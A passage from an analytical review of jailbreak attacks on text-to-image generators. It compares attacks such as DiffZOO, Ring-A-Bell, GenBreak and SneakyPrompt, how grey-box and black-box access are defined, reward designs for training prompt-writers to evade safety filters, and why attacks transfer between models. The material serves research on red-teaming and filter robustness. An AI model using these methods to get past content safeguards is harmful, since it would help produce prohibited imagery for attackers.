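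The paper also has smaller errors. QF-Attack's average for nudity should be 20.7% instead of 22.17%. A later table repeats Ring-A-Bell's violence results for three of the models, but each rate is ten points lower than in the main table. Dang and colleagues published the paper in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The abstract there still has the 8.5% claim, and the official record lists no correction.

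On nudity, Ring-A-Bell beat DiffZOO in three of the six settings, by three or four points each time. Dang and colleagues attribute this to Ring-A-Bell's access to the text encoder. DiffZOO's higher average depends heavily on Concept Ablation, where it scored 48% against Ring-A-Bell's 12%. Without that model, the averages are 60.4% against 56.0%. Concept Ablation had removed almost nothing in the test by Hsu and colleagues, where the original prompts still succeeded 58.9% of the time. They succeeded only 6% of the time in the test by Dang and colleagues, so the two papers evidently tested different things under that name.

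The lead on violence is far larger, 93.3% against 23.2%, but harder to trust. DiffZOO uses a classifier's scores to guide its search, and Dang and colleagues give Q16 as an example of such a classifier. Q16 is also used to determine whether the finished attack has succeeded. An attack that continues until Q16 classifies an image as violent will do well on that test, and Ring-A-Bell lacks this advantage because it never uses Q16. Komaei Koma and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring success with a classifier that their search hadn't used.

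The violence results are also odd, because the original prompts succeeded 16% of the time on the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion and only 1% on the medium setting, although the maximum setting is supposed to be safer. On nudity the order is as expected, and Hsu and colleagues found the expected order for both concepts. Dang and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Q16 may have been reacting to something other than violence.

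DiffZOO also gets more tries than Ring-A-Bell. It draws eight finished prompts at the start and a new set after each of its five updates, so it can test up to 48 if every set has eight. Dang and colleagues describe Ring-A-Bell as using the same prompt against every protected model. They ran Ring-A-Bell with one setting for both concepts, but chose DiffZOO's settings by trying several values on the strong version of Safe Latent Diffusion, one of the six cases in the table. The comparison with Ring-A-Bell therefore can't show how much the encoder helps.

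DiffZOO-Lite uses no encoder and no gradient, yet its average on nudity is about the same as Ring-A-Bell's, and it took less than a tenth of the time. Trying random synonyms and checking the images seems to make up for not having the encoder, at least on these models. DiffZOO did better than DiffZOO-Lite in all twelve comparisons, so its longer search probably helps, despite the doubts about the step size. It took about 18 times as long as DiffZOO-Lite on nudity and 14 times as long on violence.

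Dang and colleagues don't say whether DiffZOO's 40.3 hours are for one prompt or for all 100. The figure is more likely for all 100, or about 24 minutes per prompt, because at 40.3 hours per prompt the nudity tests alone would have taken nearly three years of computing.

QF-Attack and SneakyPrompt, an attack that uses a proxy text encoder to get past filters, did worse on nudity than the original prompts. Neither suited the task well. Zhuang and colleagues designed QF-Attack to remove things from a picture, and SneakyPrompt is meant to evade filters, but these models had no filter and were supposed to have lost the concept of nudity.

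Dang and colleagues then added Stable Diffusion's image filter to three of the models. DiffZOO's average success rate on nudity fell from 68% to 48%, and Ring-A-Bell's from 64.7% to 34.3%.

### The models behind the "online services"

The paper also has a table of results for these attacks on "online services", labelled stability.ai and DALL-E 2.

| Attack | Nudity, "stability.ai" | Nudity, "DALL-E 2" | Violence, "stability.ai" | Violence, "DALL-E 2" |
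|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF-Attack | 40% | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 50% | 54% | 35% | 45% |
| DiffZOO-Lite | 70% | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| DiffZOO | 55% | 65% | 70% | 85% |

Dang and colleagues ran these tests on an "open-source historical version" of each online service, according to the appendix, although the main text describes them as tests of the well-known services themselves. They used these versions because the services might refuse some requests. Network delays and query limits also made them cut the test to 20 prompts per concept.

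For stability.ai, the footnote links to the public Stable Diffusion repository of Stability AI, the company behind the service. For DALL-E 2, it links to a repository of tools for a pre-trained model from LAION (2022), a group that publishes open datasets and models. LAION describes the work in its project list as an attempt to reproduce DALL-E 2 and offers the weights for download on its *DALLE2-PyTorch* page. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which Hsu and colleagues tested as a commercial service in 2023, was a different model and ran behind OpenAI's own filters.

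DiffZOO still meets the strict definition in these tests because it uses only prompts and images, even though the model weights are public. But the results give no evidence about whether it can get past a commercial service's filters. Dang and colleagues switched to public models because of query limits and refusals, which a real attacker on such a service would also face.

The samples are also too small to rank the attacks. With 20 prompts and one picture for each, a single prompt counts for five percentage points, so the confidence intervals are wide. Ring-A-Bell's 54% isn't possible with 20 pictures. It may be a misprint for 55%, or the test may have used several pictures per prompt. DiffZOO-Lite beat DiffZOO in three of the four tests, so the results give no evidence that estimating the gradient is worthwhile on these models.

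### Cost and realism

The obvious objection to strict testing is that it takes too long. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs a lot of query time, which they call a common drawback of query-based methods. Ma and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for needing lengthy optimisation. On a commercial service, rate limits would slow testing further and fees would add to its cost.

But DiffZOO spends most of its time estimating gradients, which the strict definition doesn't require. DiffZOO-Lite took about two hours. Later methods use language models to run the search. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite prompts and trains it further on the target's responses. The paper also reports tests on online APIs. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a similar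 loop in which one model writes a prompt, the target draws it and another model judges the picture. BEAP also works without an encoder and needs at most 100 pictures per prompt.

CLIP-based attacks still take less work to run against many targets. An evaluator can prepare a Ring-A-Bell prompt once and try it on any number of them, while DiffZOO needs a new search for each one. Dang and colleagues present these separate searches as a strength, because each can fit the prompt to its target's defences, but an evaluator with ten services to test would have to run ten searches.

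Real attackers will use whatever is public. This practical argument for the wide definition is still a good reason not to rely on strict tests alone. If a strict attack succeeds, anyone who can open an account and run a few ordinary tools could do the same. The company learns much less from a strict attack that fails, because an attacker with CLIP might still succeed.

Strict tests are more useful for showing what the encoder contributes. An evaluator could run the same search with the target's encoder, with a different encoder and with none, keeping the judge and the number of tries the same. Komaei Koma and colleagues came close to this with BEAP and found only a small difference. DiffZOO and Ring-A-Bell differ in search method, feedback and number of tries as well as in the encoder, so comparing them does not isolate the encoder's effect.

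The strict definition is also incomplete. Dang and colleagues describe an interface that takes a prompt and returns an image, but a commercial service often returns a refusal instead. An evaluator testing a public model can switch off its filter and see images that a customer would not. Even an evaluator who knows nothing about the text encoder can therefore have much more information than someone using the service.

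## Grey-box and black-box divided by what the target returns

*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes grey-box from black-box tests by whether the attacker sees the pictures that a filter blocks. The grey-box attacker sees them but has no access to weights or gradients. The black-box attacker gets no picture when the filter fires, and has to transfer prompts developed on another model.

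The grey-box attacker sees *G*(*x*, *s*) and the decisions of the filters *A* and *B*, while the black-box attacker sees only *T*(*x*, *s*), which is ⊥ whenever either filter blocks the request. In the grey-box tests, the generator runs even if the prompt has failed a check, so the attacker also sees images that a service would never have generated.

Evaluators can apply this definition without guessing about the target, because they know whether they saw blocked pictures. It also accounts for an advantage that Dang and colleagues' strict definition leaves out. But it doesn't depend on what the attacker holds, so someone with a copy of the target's encoder, or of the entire target, is still a black-box attacker as long as the service withholds blocked pictures.

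### Two other meanings of grey-box

*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of diffusion models, defines a grey-box attacker as one who can read the denoising network's output at every step but doesn't have its weights. A black-box attacker sees only finished pictures and knows nothing about the model's internal details. Neither definition mentions filters, so neither covers a picture that the generator finished but the service withheld.

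*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) surveys attacks on models that take in pictures or sound as well as text. Jain, Arık and Thakur define a grey-box attacker as one with partial knowledge of the target or access to one of its parts, such as the encoder that turns pictures into vectors. They consider this case especially relevant because developers often combine public components with private ones. By this definition, Ring-A-Bell is a grey-box attack on any generator whose text encoder the attacker has.

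Jain and colleagues also count attacks transferred from a surrogate as black-box. For example, they classify an attack on Google's Bard chatbot as black-box, although the attackers had optimised their pictures on image encoders whose weights they held. The label therefore depends on whether the encoder is the target's own or a stand-in, as it does under Dang and colleagues' definition. The survey's table of examples lists one work, by Zhao and colleagues (2023), under both grey-box and black-box, and another, on poisoned training data, under all three levels of access.

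Of the 65 works for which Jain and colleagues give full details, 36 are black-box, 16 are white-box, 4 are grey-box, and 9 were tested at several levels of access. This count may understate how common grey-box attacks are, since an author who used a public encoder can often label the attack either grey-box or black-box.

The three definitions can classify the same test differently. Suppose a company's image service blocks pictures of rain, and the company gives an evaluator a test account that shows every finished picture, including those the filter would have blocked, along with the filter's decision on each. The evaluator has none of the service's software and sees no unfinished pictures. By Wang and colleagues' definition, this is a grey-box test because the evaluator sees the blocked pictures. Wei and colleagues would call it black-box because the evaluator sees only finished pictures,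 and so would Jain and colleagues, because the evaluator only sends inputs and reads outputs.

If the evaluator then loses the test account but gets a copy of the service's text encoder, the test becomes black-box under Wang and colleagues' definition and grey-box under Jain and colleagues', the reverse of their earlier labels. It no longer fits any of Wei and colleagues' categories, because the evaluator has some of the model's weights, which their black-box attacker lacks, but can't see the intermediate outputs that their grey-box attacker reads.

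The grey-box access that Wei and colleagues describe can also include the kind that Wang and colleagues describe. An evaluator who can read the denoising network's output up to the last step has nearly everything needed to reconstruct the finished image, even if a filter then blocks it.

### Blocked pictures as training feedback

GenBreak trains a small language model to write prompts that pass the filters and still produce a forbidden picture. The language model writes a prompt, an open image model draws it, and classifiers give the picture a harm score from 0 to 1. The training then makes high-scoring prompts more likely. Leaving aside the terms for wording and variety, the reward for one prompt is

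reward = *h* + 0.6*bh*

where *h* is the harm score and *b* is 1 if the attempt passes every filter and 0 if any filter blocks it. The first term needs the score of every picture, including the blocked ones.

In the rain example, *h* would measure how much rain is in the picture, so a downpour might score 0.9 and a light drizzle 0.1. The last column of the table shows what happens if the service withholds blocked pictures and the attacker counts each refusal as zero.

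| Picture | Filter's decision | Reward, blocked pictures visible | Reward, blocked pictures withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downpour | Passes | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Downpour | Blocks | 0.90 | 0 |
| Drizzle | Passes | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Drizzle | Blocks | 0.10 | 0 |

If the service returns blocked pictures, a blocked downpour gets a much higher reward than a drizzle that passes, so training can first find prompts that produce heavy rain and then find ones that also get it past the filter. If the service withholds blocked pictures, the two middle rows swap places, and training favours prompts that pass with hardly any rain.

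Refusals can also leave training without a useful signal. GenBreak compares prompts in groups of eight and favours those that score above the group's average. If a service independently refused each prompt 95% of the time, all eight would be refused in about 66% of groups. All eight would then score zero, and comparing them would give no information about the pictures or the filter.

Going by the published settings, one training run also used roughly 64,000 pictures (4,000 steps with 64 pictures each, and each batch used four times). A run took about 60 hours on average on one high-end graphics processor, and each combination of image model and harm category needed its own run.

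Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training depends on harm scores for the pictures, and that a commercial service doesn't provide scores for pictures it blocks. They therefore trained on two open models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. As filters, they used two text classifiers and the public image checker that many Stable Diffusion projects use.

An earlier stage of the same project needed less feedback. To collect examples for the language model, Wang and colleagues had another language model make 20 attempts from each of 500 starting prompts per category. They scored each attempt by *bh* alone and kept the top 20%. A customer could calculate that score from what a service returns, because it is zero for every refusal.

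It is still unclear how much the blocked pictures helped GenBreak. Papernotes' *GenBreak*, an online summary of the conference paper, describes tests in which Wang and colleagues removed parts of the reward, including the part for passing the filters, but none in which they trained without blocked pictures. The reward formula gives good reason to expect an advantage, but measuring it would require that experiment.

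### Refusals as feedback

An attacker can still adapt to a service that withholds blocked pictures, because the attacker learns something from each refusal and sees every picture that passes. Hsu and colleagues changed their prompts after refusals when they tested four services in 2023. In Wang and colleagues' black-box setting, the target withholds blocked pictures and the attacker doesn't use the target's responses to improve the prompts, but these two conditions need not occur together.

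Other researchers separate these conditions or name them differently. *JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) calls its attack black-box, although the attack improves its prompts with a reward from the whole system, including the safety filters. *GenBreak*, published at the same computer vision conference (CVPR 2026), uses the term for a different kind of access.

*Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that, like GenBreak, fine-tunes a language model to write prompts. Its abstract distinguishes attacks that repeatedly query the target from "no-box" attacks. "No-box" would describe GenBreak's tests on commercial services fairly well, since the attacker learned nothing from the services before submitting the final prompts.

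Some services return information that is more than a bare refusal but less than the blocked picture, such as the rounded safety scores Google provides for Imagen. If a service returned such a score for a blocked picture, the attacker would have an approximate value of *h* without seeing the picture. This case falls between Wang and colleagues' two settings, and neither label fits it well.

### Results with every picture visible

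On the open models, Wang and colleagues could measure how harmful the pictures were even when the filters blocked them. The next table shows their nudity results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A success is a picture that passes all three filters and has a harm score above 0.5. The average harm score includes blocked pictures.

| Attack | Success rate | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 5.5% | 0.933 |
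| CRT | 25.2% | 0.853 |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.8% | 0.289 |
| ART | 0.8% | 0.069 |
| PGJ | 5.0% | 0.207 |
| GenBreak | 80.7% | 0.904 |

Plain reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, and CRT are simpler methods related to GenBreak. Wang and colleagues rebuilt both with the same language model and training algorithm as GenBreak. ART, PGJ and SneakyPrompt are earlier attacks that find or rewrite prompts in other ways.

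Plain reinforcement learning and PGJ have nearly the same success rate but fail for different reasons. Plain reinforcement learning almost always made the generator draw nudity, but the filters caught most of it. PGJ mostly produced pictures with little or no nudity, so the filters often had nothing harmful to catch. Only the first result shows that the generator relies almost entirely on its filters for safety, so a developer would respond to the two differently.

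The contrast is sharper for violence. Plain reinforcement learning had an average harm score of 0.997, but only 0.08% of its prompts succeeded, or four in a test of 5,000. A customer who sent the same prompts to a service with these filters would see thousands of refusals and could not tell that almost all the blocked pictures were violent.

GenBreak's figures on the open models probably overstate its performance. It trained against the three filters used in the test, and the classifiers that scored its images in training also determined whether an attack succeeded. DiffZOO's violence results have the same weakness. CRT and plain reinforcement learning shared some of this advantage, but ART, PGJ and SneakyPrompt did not train on the classifiers' scores. Papernotes reports a correlation of 0.71 between human ratings and the classifiers' scores, which is fairly strong but does not rule out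 prompts that exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

### Results on three commercial services

For the black-box tests, Wang and colleagues drew 100 prompts at random per attack and harm category from those used on the open models. They tried each prompt once on each service. The targets were FLUX.1 [dev] on Leonardo.Ai, FLUX.1 [schnell] on fal.ai and Stability AI's Stable Image Core. (The words in brackets are the names of two versions of FLUX.1.)

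GenBreak's success rates for nudity were 70% on Leonardo.Ai, 30% on fal.ai and 47% on Stable Image Core. With 100 prompts per test, each rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. GenBreak had trained against the open models' filters but not against those on these services, so the results on the services are better evidence of transfer.

Wang and colleagues originally chose CRT and ART as the baselines for these tests because those two had outperformed the other existing attacks on the open models. The conference version added PGJ. The following table gives Papernotes' report of the comparison with PGJ on the two FLUX.1 services.

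| Service | Attack | Nudity | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.Ai | PGJ | 8% | 36% | 5% |
| Leonardo.Ai | GenBreak | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| fal.ai | PGJ | 11% | 47% | 6% |
| fal.ai | GenBreak | 30% | 80% | 75% |

GenBreak leads in every column, but its lead for nudity is only 19 points on fal.ai, compared with 62 on Leonardo.Ai. Fal.ai returned fewer forbidden pictures than Leonardo.Ai for nudity prompts, but more for violence or hate prompts.

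A prompt counted as a success only if the service returned a picture and the picture scored above 0.5 for harm. A low success rate can therefore reflect low-scoring pictures as well as refusals. PGJ had an 8% success rate for nudity on Leonardo.Ai, and the other 92 prompts led either to a refusal or to a picture that wasn't harmful enough. The preprint version of *GenBreak* (2025) separates these outcomes by reporting a plain bypass rate next to the rate for harmful pictures.

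The average harm scores on these services are harder to interpret than those on the open models, because they cover only returned pictures. If a service refused 99 prompts and returned one picture with a score of 0.95, the average would be 0.95. On an open model, the same average would mean that the prompts usually produced harmful pictures.

Wang and colleagues also report a stricter measure that excludes prompts containing any blacklisted word. GenBreak's nudity rates fall only slightly on this measure, to 65%, 27% and 43%, because most of its successful prompts contain no such word.

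The three services and GenBreak's three nudity rates are the same in the 2025 preprint and the 2026 conference version. In the title, "Text-to-Image Generators" became "Text-to-Image Generation". The later version's supplement adds nudity tests on Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, two services with undisclosed models, and uses a judge that GenBreak hadn't trained on.

### Hosted models with public weights

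These commercial targets were partly public, because Black Forest Labs, which developed FLUX.1, publishes the weights of both the dev and schnell versions. Leonardo.Ai and fal.ai mainly hid their safeguards from the attacker, along with any changes they had made to the models or the prompts.

Wang and colleagues trained GenBreak on Stable Diffusion and didn't use the FLUX.1 weights. Their tests are black-box by their own definition because the services withheld blocked pictures. The tests also meet the wide definition if it is only about the access an attack uses. If it is about the access an attacker could have, the two FLUX.1 tests are much harder to classify, since anyone could have downloaded the generator and computed gradients through it.

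Public weights also weaken the distinction based on feedback. An evaluator who gets a refusal from fal.ai can run the same prompt on a local copy of FLUX.1 [schnell] and see roughly what the service would have drawn. The service's decision and the local picture together come close to the feedback that Wang and colleagues call grey-box, although the service never released the blocked picture. The local picture only approximates the blocked one, because the starting noise will differ and the service may rewrite the prompt or use a modified model.

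A local copy would also help evaluators interpret the published rates, which don't show whether a low rate is due to the safeguards or the generator. Suppose someone ran GenBreak's 100 nudity prompts on an unfiltered copy of FLUX.1 [schnell]. If 90 of them produced nudity, fal.ai's 30% would suggest that its safeguards had stopped about 60 harmful pictures. If only 35 did, the safeguards would have stopped about five, and the low rate would mostly reflect what the generator draws from prompts developed on Stable Diffusion.

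## How far transfer depends on parts the proxy and target share

GenBreak's prompts were developed on Stable Diffusion but also worked on hosted versions of FLUX.1, which another company built. But Dang and colleagues treat a shared text encoder as a serious advantage and credit Ring-A-Bell's best results to it. If sharing an encoder makes little difference to an attack, there is less reason to include it in the definition of black-box access.

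Much of the evidence is correlational. Attacks transfer better between some pairs of models than others, but the pairs usually differ in several ways, so few comparisons isolate the effect of a single shared part.

### Why a shared encoder should help

Fix the starting noise *s*, and let *D* be everything in the generator after the text encoder, so that the picture is *G*(*x*, *s*) = *D*(*E*(*x*), *s*). Assume that changing the prompt's vectors by some distance changes the picture by at most *L* times that distance:

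‖*D*(*c*, *s*) − *D*(*c*′, *s*)‖ ≤ *L*‖*c* − *c*′‖

An attacker who has *E* can search for a text *x̂* whose encoding lies within a distance δ of the encoding of *x*. A target with the same encoder will compute the same vectors for both texts, so

‖*G*(*x̂*, *s*) − *G*(*x*, *s*)‖ ≤ *L*δ

The attacker now has two prompts that steer the target in nearly the same way, before sending the target anything. Ring-A-Bell relies on this, using its strengthened vector *v* in place of *E*(*x*).

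The bound is useful only if *L* is reasonably small, but it may not be, because the denoising network runs many times and small differences can grow. Suppose each of 50 steps multiplies any existing difference in the unfinished picture by 1.1 and adds *M* times the difference in the prompt's vectors. The final difference could then be about 1,164*M*δ, compared with at most 50*M*δ if existing differences didn't grow.

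Similar pictures may also be useless to the attacker. If a developer has retrained the denoising network to produce a dry street when asked for rain, another text with the same encoding will produce a dry street too.

The bound doesn't cover filters. A prompt filter that checks the words can block one of two texts with identical encodings, and two almost identical pictures can fall on opposite sides of an image filter's cut-off. In either case, the output *T*(*x*, *s*) jumps from a picture to ⊥, however small δ is. A service that rewrites prompts adds a further gap, because its encoder receives text that the attacker didn't choose.

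A proxy may also share only some of the target's parts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one text encoder, but Stable Diffusion XL has two, as *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes, and *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) studies the several encoders of Stable Diffusion 3. If a target with two encoders joins their vectors end to end, the total distance is √(δ₁² + δ₂²). An attacker who has only the first encoder might reduce δ₁ to 0.1 while δ₂ stays at 1, which leaves a total of about 1.005, almost all of it from the second encoder.

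If the target has a different encoder, transfer depends on how the two encoders are related. Suppose the proxy encodes "a tram in the rain" as (1, 0) and "a wet tram" as (0.98, 0.20). The cosine between these vectors is 0.98, so the proxy treats the two prompts as nearly the same. If the target encoder rotates both vectors by the same angle, the cosine stays at 0.98. If it instead stretches the second axis tenfold, the vectors become (1, 0) and (0.98, 2.0), and the cosine falls to 0.44. A search on the proxy then gives poor guidance, because prompts that are close together in the proxy are far apart in the target.

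Attacks can transfer without a shared encoder, since two models can produce similar images from the same words. In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025), prompts developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded more than half the time on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.

### SneakyPrompt with the right and the wrong encoder

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the few direct comparisons between a proxy text encoder identical to the target's and a different one. The attacker pays for each prompt sent to an online generator and gets back either a picture or a sign that the filter blocked the request. The attacker can also query a local text encoder without limit.

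Yang and colleagues' threat model covers two cases. If the target's encoder is private, as they say DALL·E 2's version of CLIP is, the attacker uses a related public encoder and hopes that the two behave alike. If the target's encoder is public, as with Stable Diffusion, the attacker can run an exact copy. They describe the access in both cases as "closed-box", their term for black-box. Dang and colleagues' strict definition of black-box would exclude the second case.

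SneakyPrompt combines a proxy attack with a query attack. A reinforcement-learning agent proposes changes to a prompt, and the target's filter passes or blocks each attempt. When the target returns an image, the attacker uses CLIP to measure how well it matches the original prompt, and the search stops once the cosine similarity reaches 0.26. The next table gives the comparison on Stable Diffusion. "Reused" means the attacker resubmitted a finished prompt with new starting noise.

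| Measure | Different encoder | Target's own encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Success, first use | 100% | 100% |
| Success, reused | 69.35% | 68.87% |
| Image distance (FID), first use | 108.31 | 97.25 |
| Image distance (FID), reused | 148.64 | 143.88 |
| Average queries per prompt | 9.51 | 9.60 |

Using the target's own encoder lowered the first-use FID score by about 10% but made no real difference to the success rate or the number of queries. FID measures how far apart two collections of images are, and a lower score is better for the attacker. The reference collection here is 1,000 images that Stable Diffusion generated from the original prompts with no filter.

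This is close to a controlled test, but success on first use was already 100% with the wrong encoder, so the right one could not raise it. The improvement in image quality is also hard to interpret. Two CLIP models can give different cosine similarities for the same image and prompt, so a threshold of 0.26 may be stricter with one than with the other.

The comparison also used the encoder where an exact copy should matter least, because the encoder only scored finished pictures and the attacker learned about the target from the target itself. Another version of the attack by Yang and colleagues scores a candidate prompt by the distance between its encoding and the original's, without looking at the picture. That version depends on the proxy to predict how the target will process the prompt, as in the bound. It needed only 2.18 queries on average and succeeded 96.42% of the time, but its pictures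 were further from the reference, at 149.21. The comparison of encoders did not include this version, so the effect of a mismatch on it remains untested.

SneakyPrompt succeeded 57.15% of the time on DALL·E 2, where the encoders differed. The encoder may not explain the drop from 100%, because the generator and the filter had also changed. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested BEAP, another attack that uses the target's pictures, and also found little difference between the shared encoder and another one.

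### Attacks on words and attacks on vectors

If the target's vectors are the proxy's, all rotated by the same angle, the two tram prompts stay close because the attacker sends words and the target encodes them itself. An attacker who inserted the proxy's vectors directly would do much worse. After a quarter turn, for example, the target represents "a tram in the rain" as (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0 with the proxy's vector for the same words, (1, 0).

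Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, base a general argument on this difference. Altered photographs transfer between image classifiers, and hostile texts transfer between language models, but two earlier studies couldn't get altered images to transfer between vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. To explain this, Gupta and colleagues distinguish attacks on the input, such as words or pixels, from attacks on the representation, the numbers a model computes from the input.

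Their proof uses two simple networks. One computes representations φ(*x*) and turns them into an output with fixed weights *w*:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

Suppose one network has the representations φ(*x*) and the weights *w*, and another has the representations *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Qᵀw*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and an altered input does the same harm to both. If the attacker instead adds a vector *d* to the representation, the output changes by *w* · *d* in the first network and by *w* · (*Qd*) in the second. These are equal only if *Q* doesn't change the component of *d* along *w*.

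If *Q* is a random rotation, the best attack on one network has an average effect of zero on the other, and it pushes the output the wrong way half the time. For a representation with *H* dimensions, the effect on the other network is typically about √(2/(π*H*)) of its original size. With 768 dimensions, that is roughly 3%, and the chance that at least a fifth of the effect carries over is less than one in two million.

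Gupta and colleagues then ran three sets of experiments, the cleanest of which used ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training data that differed only in their random starting point. Altered images transferred well between them. Attacks that changed the representations at an inner layer worked on the classifiers they were made for but mostly failed on the others, with some transfer at the earliest layer. A shared architecture and training set were therefore not enough to make attacks on representations transfer reliably.

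For language models, 80 vectors optimised to be placed in front of a request mostly failed to transfer to independently developed models of the same width. They transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, made by further training on three different datasets. The representations of any two of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Another similarity measure, CKA, was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA ignores rotations, so it can miss the kind of difference that matters in the proof.

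Gupta and colleagues optimised texts on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. The success rate for a single text ranged from 0 to 100%, and was generally higher when the models shared a language model. Images had failed to transfer in the earlier work, but changes made after the stage that converts image features into the language model's format did transfer. They concluded that this conversion stage differs too much between models for ordinary image attacks to transfer.

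They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that their results with optimised vectors varied a good deal between runs. The experiment with the 13 Llama versions also doesn't isolate the effect of geometry, because those versions share nearly everything else. Applying the argument to image generators is an extrapolation, because they tested none.

Ring-A-Bell falls on the input side of the distinction because the attack produces text. For that text to work on a target with a different encoder, the encoder has to keep the relevant texts close together, but its vectors don't have to line up with the proxy's. Rotating all of the proxy's vectors together, for example, would change their directions but keep the distances between them.

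### Models with a common ancestor

Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, used vectors to attack four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with a concept removed by a different method. All four came from the same base model and had the same type of text encoder.

The attack starts from an existing technique called textual inversion. The attacker invents a word and gives it a vector *v*, then takes some pictures of, for example, a dog and adds noise to them. The search adjusts *v* until a prompt such as "a photo of [invented word]" helps the network estimate the noise as well as possible:

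minimise 𝔼 ‖*n* − ε(*zₜ*, *c*(*v*), *t*)‖² over *v*

Here *n* is the noise the attacker added, *zₜ* is the noisy picture, and *c*(*v*) is the encoded prompt containing the invented word. If the search works, the invented word makes the model draw dogs.

Van Gogh's style gives the clearest comparison, because none of the four models produced it without an attack. The table shows how often each vector brought the style back. An asterisk marks a test on the model the attacker used to find the vector.

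| Where the attacker found the vector | Unified Concept Editing | Erased Stable Diffusion | Forget-Me-Not | Concept Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not model | 1% | 9% | 51%* | 60% |
| Concept Ablation model | 26% | 3% | 1% | 44%* |
| Original Stable Diffusion, with Han and colleagues' search | 38% | 34% | 54% | 55% |

The vector from the Forget-Me-Not model worked 60% of the time on the Concept Ablation model, which was better than it did on the Forget-Me-Not model itself. The vector from the Concept Ablation model worked only 1% of the time on the Forget-Me-Not model. Both tests involve the same pair of models, so shared parts alone can't explain the difference.

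Transfer also depends on the concept. For dogs, the vector from the Forget-Me-Not model succeeded 82% of the time on that model and between 86% and 93% on the other three. For English springer spaniels, a narrower concept, it succeeded 92% of the time on the Forget-Me-Not model and between 2% and 12% on the others. The 92% overstates the attack's effect, since that model still generated springers 69% of the time without any attack.

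Han and colleagues think ordinary textual inversion finds vectors too close to the removed word, where removal methods have most of their effect. Their method finds a vector on the original model, retrains that local copy so the vector produces a neutral picture, then searches again. Repeating this pushes the search towards less obvious vectors. In a test on a public figure's face, vectors from the original model mostly failed without the retraining step and did increasingly well with it. The proxy, encoder and targets stayed the same, so this is controlled evidence that the search method affects transfer.

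These results only partly agree with the experiment on the Llama versions. The four image generators are also closely related, yet some vectors barely transferred. One likely reason is that the developers had retrained the generators specifically to break the link between certain vectors and certain pictures, while the Llama versions had gone through general training.

Han and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the removal method and never uses the altered model during the search. But the attacker still has to insert a vector into the target, which a service that accepts only words doesn't allow. The search also produces a set of candidate vectors, and if the attacker tries them on the target to find the best one, the attack includes queries to the target.

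In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between protected models using ordinary text. Three of the models leave the text encoder unchanged: Erased Stable Diffusion, Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting, and Receler. The fourth, AdvUnlearn, has a retrained text encoder. The table shows how often prompts that had succeeded on one model also succeeded on another.

| Prompts from | Erased Stable Diffusion | Safe Latent Diffusion | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
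|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | – | 59% | 41% | 10% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 44% | – | 40% | 11% |
| Receler | 45% | 73% | – | 11% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64% | 77% | 70% | – |

The table gives mixed evidence on how much a shared encoder matters. Prompts developed on models with the original encoder rarely worked on AdvUnlearn, which has a retrained encoder (last column). But prompts developed on AdvUnlearn transferred better than any others (last row), even though the target models don't share its encoder.

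A simpler explanation is that AdvUnlearn is hard to attack. Liu and colleagues succeeded with only 30.5% of their nudity prompts on it, the lowest rate of the four models, and prompts that work on the hardest model may be strong enough to work on the others. Their choice of starting prompts may also have inflated the apparent transfer. For each model, they kept only prompts that had failed on that model without an attack, so a starting prompt in the AdvUnlearn set could already have worked on Safe Latent Diffusion. Without the success rates of the unaltered prompts on every model, readers can't tell from the table how much of the apparent transfer comes from the attack.

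### Small changes to pictures

Some generators edit an existing picture according to a prompt, so an attacker can alter the picture as well as the prompt. A photographer might use such an attack defensively, making faint changes to a photograph so that editing software produces poor results. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) tests whether changes made to attack one editing model also work on another. The attack changes the picture slightly, in a way meant to alter the output of a chosen part of the model as much as possible.

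The study used three versions of Stable Diffusion, plus Instruct-pix2pix, an editing model with a different structure. The next table gives CLIP scores for attacks on the denoising network. Each score measures how well the edited picture matches the prompt, so a lower score means a more damaging attack.

| Disturbance made on | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Instruct-pix2pix |
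|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 34.54 | 34.74 | 32.03 | 34.45 |
| Random noise | 34.05 | 34.18 | 31.77 | 33.98 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 30.93 | 31.40 | 29.13 | 33.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 29.73 | 29.89 | 28.48 | 33.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.85 | 33.94 | 27.98 | 33.90 |
| Instruct-pix2pix | 34.08 | 34.02 | 30.52 | 31.65 |

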